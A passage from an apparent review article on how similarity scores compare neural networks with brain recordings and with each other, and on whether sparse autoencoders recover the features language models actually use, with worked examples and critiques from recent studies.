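This holds for RSA with straight-line distances and for regression without a penalty. An encoding model also measures prediction in only one direction. If the second network lost its unit for large things, the first would still predict it perfectly, but the second would no longer predict the first perfectly.

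None of the three scores depends on how the network uses its activity. A unit that nothing uses, like unit B in the two-pixel network, counts as much as any other.

A score can also ignore too many differences to be useful. Some scores stay the same under any reversible linear change to a network's activity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that such scores generally can't distinguish two networks if each has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison. Testing an encoding model on new images helps prevent the most severe form of this problem.

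### Can a score pick out the right architecture?

Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on Brain-Score's macaque data. The scores were nearly the same in three areas, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. V1 was the only area where some networks clearly stood out, and their designers had built in known properties of V1.

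These architectures may be equally good models of the cortex, or the score may be insensitive to their differences. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. The candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which alternately mixes information across parts of the image and across features. They used each in turn as the "brain". The matching candidate had the same architecture and training data as the "brain" but different random initial weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the two networks had identical weights.

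The conditions were much better than in a real experiment. The "recordings" covered 3,000 units per layer, had no noise, and came from 3,200 images of artificial objects. The right answer was always among the candidates.

Linear regression usually identified the right architecture, but it was wrong for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, matched the recurrent CORnet-S best, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 was recurrent. This matters because neuroscientists have used the same kind of comparison to argue that the visual cortex relies on recurrence.

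CKA scored the correct candidate highest every time, though some wrong candidates came close. The margins grew when Han and colleagues used all the units instead of a sample. Doing the same for a brain would require recording far more neurons than anyone can at present.

They also measured how clearly a score separates the right architecture from the wrong ones:

identifiability = (score of the right one − average of the wrong ones) / (score of the right one + average of the wrong ones)

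If the right architecture scored 0.8 and the other five averaged 0.6, the index would be 0.2 / 1.4 = 0.14. The index has the same form as the one for a unit's selectivity, and averaging causes a problem here too. The five wrong architectures could score 0.85, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5, which also average 0.6. The index would still be 0.14, even though one wrong architecture scored higher than the right one.

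The index was higher in deeper layers and depended on the images. Even in early layers, photographs and artificial objects separated the architectures better than pictures of texture and noise, which Brain-Score used for V1 and V2. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture and noise pictures, compared with about 3,000 in each of the other sets.

A neuroscientist would usually ask a broader question, such as whether the cortex works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues tested whether similarity scores can answer this kind of question, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers and leaving out the target's exact architecture. Across three target networks, they found no significant difference between the two families in 15 layers with CKA and in 10 with regression. The details of a particular network often affected its score more than its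 family did.

They also noticed that AlexNet predicted the macaque brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If one AlexNet can't predict another any better than that, even the right model of the brain may be unable to score higher.

### Twins that differ and strangers that agree

*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), by Johannes Mehrer, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues, had already shown how much copies of one network can differ. The team trained image classifiers that were identical except for their random initial weights. The copies were about equally accurate, but RSA showed substantial differences in their middle and later layers. The relations between categories were largely the same across copies, while the arrangement of examples within a category varied. A comparison between two architectures therefore needs several copies of each, because the difference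 between architectures may be no larger than the difference between copies.

A low similarity score can be misleading too. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), by Niru Maheswaranathan and others, analysed thousands of recurrent networks trained on simple tasks, such as remembering three bits. The geometry of their activity varied a lot with the architecture, so scores based on geometry made the networks look different. But fixed-point analysis found a shared mechanism, in which the fixed points and the transitions between them usually had the same arrangement across architectures.

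The opposite error is also possible, since RSA and CKA could not distinguish the digit networks. RSA also overweights easy features. Both high and low similarity scores are therefore weak evidence about mechanism.

### A recovery test with human noise

The test by Han and colleagues had no noise, so it probably made the scores look better than they are. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a more realistic version, using human judgments instead of brain recordings. Their data came from people who had looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. A network can do this task by picking the two most similar photographs and rejecting the third.

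Researchers fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks' activations to 4.5 million human choices. They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people's choices have. They tested how well all 20 networks could predict these choices, fitting a new transformation for each network. If prediction accuracy identifies the right model, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

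With a few thousand choices to learn from, the right network ranked first less than 20% of the time. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method works to some extent, but few experiments come anywhere near millions of trials.

The mistakes were systematic. A version of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, often fit best when other networks had generated the data. Giving all the networks the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The linear transformation was a large part of the problem, because it changed some networks so much that others could match them. When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, the right network was easier to identify, but all the networks predicted human choices less well. A researcher who chooses the method with the best predictions will therefore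 tend to choose one that is bad at telling models apart.

These percentages apply to one behavioural task and one set of networks, so the problem could be milder or worse with brain recordings. The test was too easy in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, and no one expects any of today's networks to be the true model of a brain.

### What does a high brain score mean?

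The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues think that researchers have read far too much into brain scores, mainly because the scores can be confounded. Suppose a network recognises objects by texture, while part of the visual cortex responds to shape. Texture and shape are correlated in ordinary photographs, since things with fur tend to be shaped like animals. An encoding model could then predict the cortex's responses to shape from the network's responses to texture, even for new photographs of the same kind. A controlled experiment could separate texture from shape with images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

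In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point to a well-known 2021 result in which language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to sentences. But in three of the four data sets, explainable variance was only 4 to 10% of the total variance. The models also predicted activity outside the language areas, in some analyses better than activity inside them.

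Bowers and colleagues also discuss experiments that went beyond correlation, in which researchers replaced the activity in one layer of an image classifier with a linear transformation of a person's brain activity for the same picture. The classifier still did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence of similar representations. But its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. Bowers and colleagues add that even a better result wouldn't rule out confounds, because a transformation could turn shape signals into texture signals as easily as the reverse.

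The defenders include James DiCarlo, whose group runs Brain-Score, and Tal Golan, who later ran the odd-one-out test. DiCarlo and his co-authors see no alternative to open benchmarks and note that a benchmark can include controlled experiments. They were adding one on how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, and reported that some networks came within the range of human results, though every network tested in the original study had failed. Golan and his co-authors argue that controlled experiments answer specific questions but may not show how a system handles realistic scenes. Large sets of natural images allow broader comparisons, they argue, but the results may be inconclusive. They want models that explain both kinds of data.

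Both sides accept controlled experiments, and Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon neural networks as models of vision. They list cases where networks did well, such as reproducing human illusions about how glossy a surface is. The two sides disagree about how much a high score on natural images shows before anyone has done the controlled experiments. The recovery tests support Bowers and colleagues here, because the best predictor was sometimes the wrong network even when the right one was among the candidates. The scores can still rule out models that predict badly, and an engineer who wants to stimulate a brain area may need only good predictions.

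### Brains as the standard

A score of 0.55 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good score would be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other brains as the standard. Researchers calculate the distance between every pair of brains and between the model and each brain, using whatever measure suits their question. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A complete model of an organism must also behave like that organism.

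For macaque inferior temporal cortex and mouse visual cortex, the best models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, so benchmarks for these areas leave little room for improvement. For the dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, the best models remain far below the similarity between animals. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers need new benchmarks more than slightly better scores on the old ones.

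The test is stricter than a ranking, but poor data make it easier to pass. Having few animals and noisy recordings makes brains look less alike and makes a difference harder to detect statistically. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the problem to the data rather than the test.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. The best networks matched or beat the similarity between two people in almost every visual area when judged by encoding models, but not when judged by RSA. Several very different networks also tied for first place in most areas.

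Höfling and colleagues broke the ties by looking at how each brain area relates to all the others. One person's V1 most closely resembles another person's V1 and resembles other areas to differing degrees. This pattern is much the same from person to person. A good model of V1 should reproduce it, so the model shouldn't predict areas for complex shapes as well as it predicts V1. Every model matched these patterns less well than people matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns poorly for most areas.

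Brain scores can also fail to show what a network has learned, because a trained network and an untrained one with the same score may be predicting different parts of the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used scans of eight people who had seen the same photographs repeatedly. For each visual area, they found the activity patterns that were reproducible across viewings and checked which of them a network's predictions captured. In 29 comparisons, a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture had almost the same prediction accuracy. In 21 of these, the trained network captured clearly more of the reproducible patterns, by a margin that few equally accurate pairs of human brains reached.

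### Are networks converging?

Similarity scores also support a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that as networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The most striking evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between networks and the human brain, but adds that the link between convergence and performance has appeared only with a score based on nearest neighbours.

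That score uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten pictures nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score is the average fraction of the two lists that match, counting a picture and its own caption as a match. It depends only on which items are neighbours, so their distances can differ between the models.

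Part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA is above zero even for two sets of random activations, and that it rises with the number of units. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings between pictures and captions many times, repeated the whole search each time and set a threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores would normally exceed:

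calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero, and a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the nearest-neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

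*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. CKA covers all the data and depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour score is local and ignores distances. The paper adds a score that covers all the data but ignores distances. It finds the set of links in each network that joins all the items with the smallest total length, then measures how many links two networks share. This score also rose with ability after calibration. Giving less credit to shared links whose lengths differed weakened the agreement and flattened the trend. Under the most tolerant setting, a shared link with length 3 in one network and 4 in the other gets 75% of the credit, but under the next most tolerant it gets practically none.

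*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that networks with different widths and training objectives generally can't represent inputs at exactly the same distances from one another, while nearly all networks match under a loose enough definition of similarity. Anyone who claims that networks converge therefore has to specify which differences they are ignoring.

Even shared neighbours may be weak evidence of similarity when the collection is small. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the few other vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million, and the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a car in the same pose for the vision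 model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a side effect of having more data.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories and differ in the detail. Longer captions raised the RSA score, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The score then levelled off at 51 to 58% of the level that vision models reach with each other. Newer language models also fell short of the original trend when the researchers measured ability by reasoning tests.

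Agreement on broad categories is still a real finding, and it helps explain why so many different networks get similar brain scores. But Koepke and colleagues note that one would expect this agreement from models trained on overlapping internet data. It also doesn't show how each network forms the categories, since a network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape could both represent horses as similar to zebras.

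## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a network uses?

Similarity scores compare the activity of whole layers but don't identify the features in that activity. To find those features, many interpretability researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The idea comes from research on vision.

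### From photographs to language models

Horace Barlow suggested, as *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* recounts, that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active as possible at any time. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested what this principle would produce. They described photographs as sums:

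image = strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …

A learning algorithm adjusted the patterns until the sums matched the photographs with most strengths close to zero. Each resulting pattern resembled what a simple cell in V1 responds to, which is detail of a certain size and angle in a small patch of the image. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the case with more patterns than the image has dimensions. Most SAEs likewise have more features than their input has dimensions.

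The algorithm learned these patterns from photographs, without any recordings of neurons. So when researchers apply the same idea to a language model's activations, the features they find may reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model has learned.

### How an SAE works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use an SAE with an encoder and a decoder:

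- feature activations = ReLU(E × (x − c) + b)
- reconstruction = D × feature activations + c

Here x is the list of activations in the layer, E and D are grids of weights, and b and c are lists of learned constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

where λ sets how strongly the SAE favours using few features.

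Take the layer that stores fur, wheels and water in two units, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has learned these directions for both its encoder and its decoder, and its constants are zero. A picture full of wheels produces the activations −1 and 1.74:

| Feature | Encoder's sum | Feature activation | Contribution to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
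| Fur | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | −1, 1.74 |
| Water | −1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The reconstruction is exact, but it would also be exact with feature activations of 1, 3 and 1, because equal amounts of the three features cancel. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first.

The penalty can also lead the SAE to learn the wrong features. Suppose fur and wheels nearly always appear together because most of the photographs show dogs in cars. Together, fur and wheels at strength 1 produce activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The penalty for representing these activations with both features is 0.2, but with a single feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) it is only 0.1. The SAE would therefore tend to learn a dog-in-a-car feature even if the network used fur and wheels separately.

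The sparse autoencoder method assumes that activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are actually made of such features or the features are just a convenient description. In a later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers again reported interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features".

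Newer types of SAE enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with 512 units in its feed-forward layer. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 features separated out much more specific patterns, and one of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. No single unit responded in the same way.

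They then tested the feature's effect on the model's output. This is an independent check, because an SAE is trained only on a layer's activations, not on how later parts of the network use them. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic script. An SAE trained on a second model with different random initial weights contained a very similar feature.

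The researchers chose this example partly because it was easy to analyse, but they also ran a broader test. The language model Claude described each feature from the text that activated it, then used the description to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for single units, compared with 50% for guessing.

### High scores from random networks

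Tens of thousands of features are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually automate the checking. A language model describes each feature from examples of text that activate it. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAEs get high automated interpretability scores only on trained models. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models.

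The features in random language models can reflect real patterns in the text. People online compared them to an experiment in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to photographs, but the salmon's "responses" were noise, which the researchers had deliberately left uncorrected to make a point about statistics.

A little algebra shows how such patterns survive. Suppose a layer's input is a sparse sum D × z, where z lists the strengths of the features. If the layer multiplies its input by random weights W, the result is

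W × (D × z) = (W × D) × z

The strengths stay the same, and only the directions change. If the word "file" has its own direction in the input, it will generally have one in the output too. Nonlinear functions complicate this, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with ReLU units seemed to preserve sparse structure and perhaps add some.

One of their controls supports this explanation. They took a trained model and replaced the input for each token with new noise every time the token appeared, so that a token such as "file" no longer had a consistent direction. The interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

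An SAE can therefore find a feature that correctly indicates the word *file* even in a random network, which has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, most features remained specific to one or a few tokens.

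Defenders of SAEs emphasized these single-token features. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that they are the easiest kind to describe, which raises the average score. Another reply mentions that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights in 2023. The researchers found many single-token features, and others they could not interpret.

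These replies defend SAEs convincingly, but the score is still flawed because it gives a feature for "file" as much credit as one for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues mostly agree with the defenders. Their paper's original title said that SAEs "can interpret randomly initialized transformers", while the current title is about metrics. They also say that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones.

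### How many known features does an SAE find?

In one experiment from the second major test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used data whose true features were known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE room for exactly 3,200 features and set it to use about 20 at a time.

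When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to one of the SAE's directions was above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. They mainly found the most common features. A feature that appears once in 300,000 examples adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it.

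The artificial data were unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, versus about one for every 14 in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues compared on a real model. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the crowding didn't make those features impossible to find. TopK again did best on a separate artificial data set with related features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

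### Freezing part of the SAE

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov and colleagues also ran experiments in which the language model was trained as usual but part of the SAE stayed random or nearly so. They compared a fully trained SAE with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values.
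- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

One test, probing, picks the single feature that best distinguishes a concept and trains a classifier on that feature. Another, causal editing, tries to change one fact in the model without changing others, for example by changing its output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its output for the language spoken there as French.

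The best restricted versions nearly matched the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores come from different versions. This is how BatchTopK did on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
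| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version did well on every test. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, over three layers in two language models.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues designed it to test their suspicion that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which tiny changes to random weights produce most of the improvement. They calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to a meaningful one. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far more than the 0.02 or so typical of two random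 directions in this layer, so the soft-frozen SAE could contain approximate versions of the learned features. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with completely frozen directions it was about 0.56.

The scores of the fully frozen versions are harder to explain away. These SAEs have 73,728 features, so some will match almost any concept by chance, and the probing test selects the best match. The editing test also learns which features to swap, so it can usefully combine features that mean little individually. This selection doesn't affect the test in which Claude predicted a feature's effects, because Claude based its descriptions only on the text that activated the feature.

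In the other two layers, the editing test hardly measured anything. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

These results show that SAEs with random parts can get high scores, so a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has found features the network uses. They don't show that the features aren't real, because an SAE could find many real features and still score only slightly higher than random directions, which nearly pass the test. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE.

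Better tests would also help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard tests repeatedly on the same SAE, for the same layer of Gemma. Two single runs of the probing test had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. That is slightly more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. Two other common scores could get worse as an SAE trained longer. The most reliable test was a newer version of probing with 113 data sets instead of five, but even that was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

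### Do the same features come back?

An SAE also starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it from different starting weights and see whether the same features return. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as returning in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About half the features returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% returned in at most 5% of them.

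In the same test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features was far lower. The random network's features could still get high interpretability scores, so measuring stability revealed a difference that those scores did not.

Other estimates of stability vary widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match of 93.3% for SAEs with only 15 features, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. Stability depends on the size of the dictionary and the type of SAE.

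In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But they weren't just noise, because their directions lay in a lower-dimensional region that was much the same in every run. SAEs may describe the same region with different features, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. If so, the region could be meaningful even though no single feature in it is.

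Stability doesn't show that the network uses a feature, either. If fur and wheels always appeared together, every SAE might learn the same dog-in-a-car feature. The original design, with ReLU and a penalty, was the most stable type in this comparison but explained less of the variance than TopK.

Comparing SAE features with a known target can also distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare in the data.

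The contrast also appears with a different way of searching for features, described in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026). That method found none of 175 candidates in random versions of a Qwen and a Gemma model, and 11 in a random version of Mistral 7B.

### The case for larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends SAEs with a theory of when they should work. It assumes that every activation pattern is an exact sum of at most K features, and that the features appear in sufficiently varied combinations. It then proves that any smaller dictionary that still describes every pattern exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features.

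They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. This person might invent one word for both, but to describe a tree on its own they would then need a second word that cancels the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better as soon as either appears alone. By the same reasoning, the dog-in-a-car feature would split into separate features if the data included enough dogs without cars and cars without dogs.

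The theory predicts that small SAEs find the most common features and that larger SAEs keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that convert text into lists of numbers, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features also appeared at every larger size. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal components computed from different collections mostly had no overlap, and never more than 15%.

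They also explain why a broad feature often splits into narrower ones and disappears as an SAE grows. This had worried researchers because it suggests that the features depend on an arbitrary choice of size. In some cases the broad feature came back when the SAE grew further, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that SAE features are less arbitrary than critics thought, but weaker evidence that the models use them, because features that only reflect the text could also persist as dictionaries grow. The random GPT-2 is some evidence against this explanation, since the text alone produced few stable features there.

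The theory also fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs recover mostly common features, but the result is still a failure because their SAEs had room for all 3,200 features. The theory covers dictionaries that reconstruct almost as well as possible and whose directions meet certain conditions, and ordinary training may not produce such a dictionary.

### Alternatives

Some researchers are trying to improve SAEs or the methods for evaluating them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and explained nearly as much variance. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes scoring features without written descriptions, so that a poor description can't lower a good feature's score.

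Others have moved away from SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which simpler methods outperformed SAEs on practical tasks such as steering, and a March 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research. Circuits of single units, like those Arora and colleagues found in Llama, are another alternative because they don't require a second network.

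One commenter in the forum discussion also welcomed the decision by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to work on methods that analyse a network's weights instead of its activations. Activations depend on both the network and its input text, so starting from the weights should make it harder to mistake a property of the text for something the network has learned.
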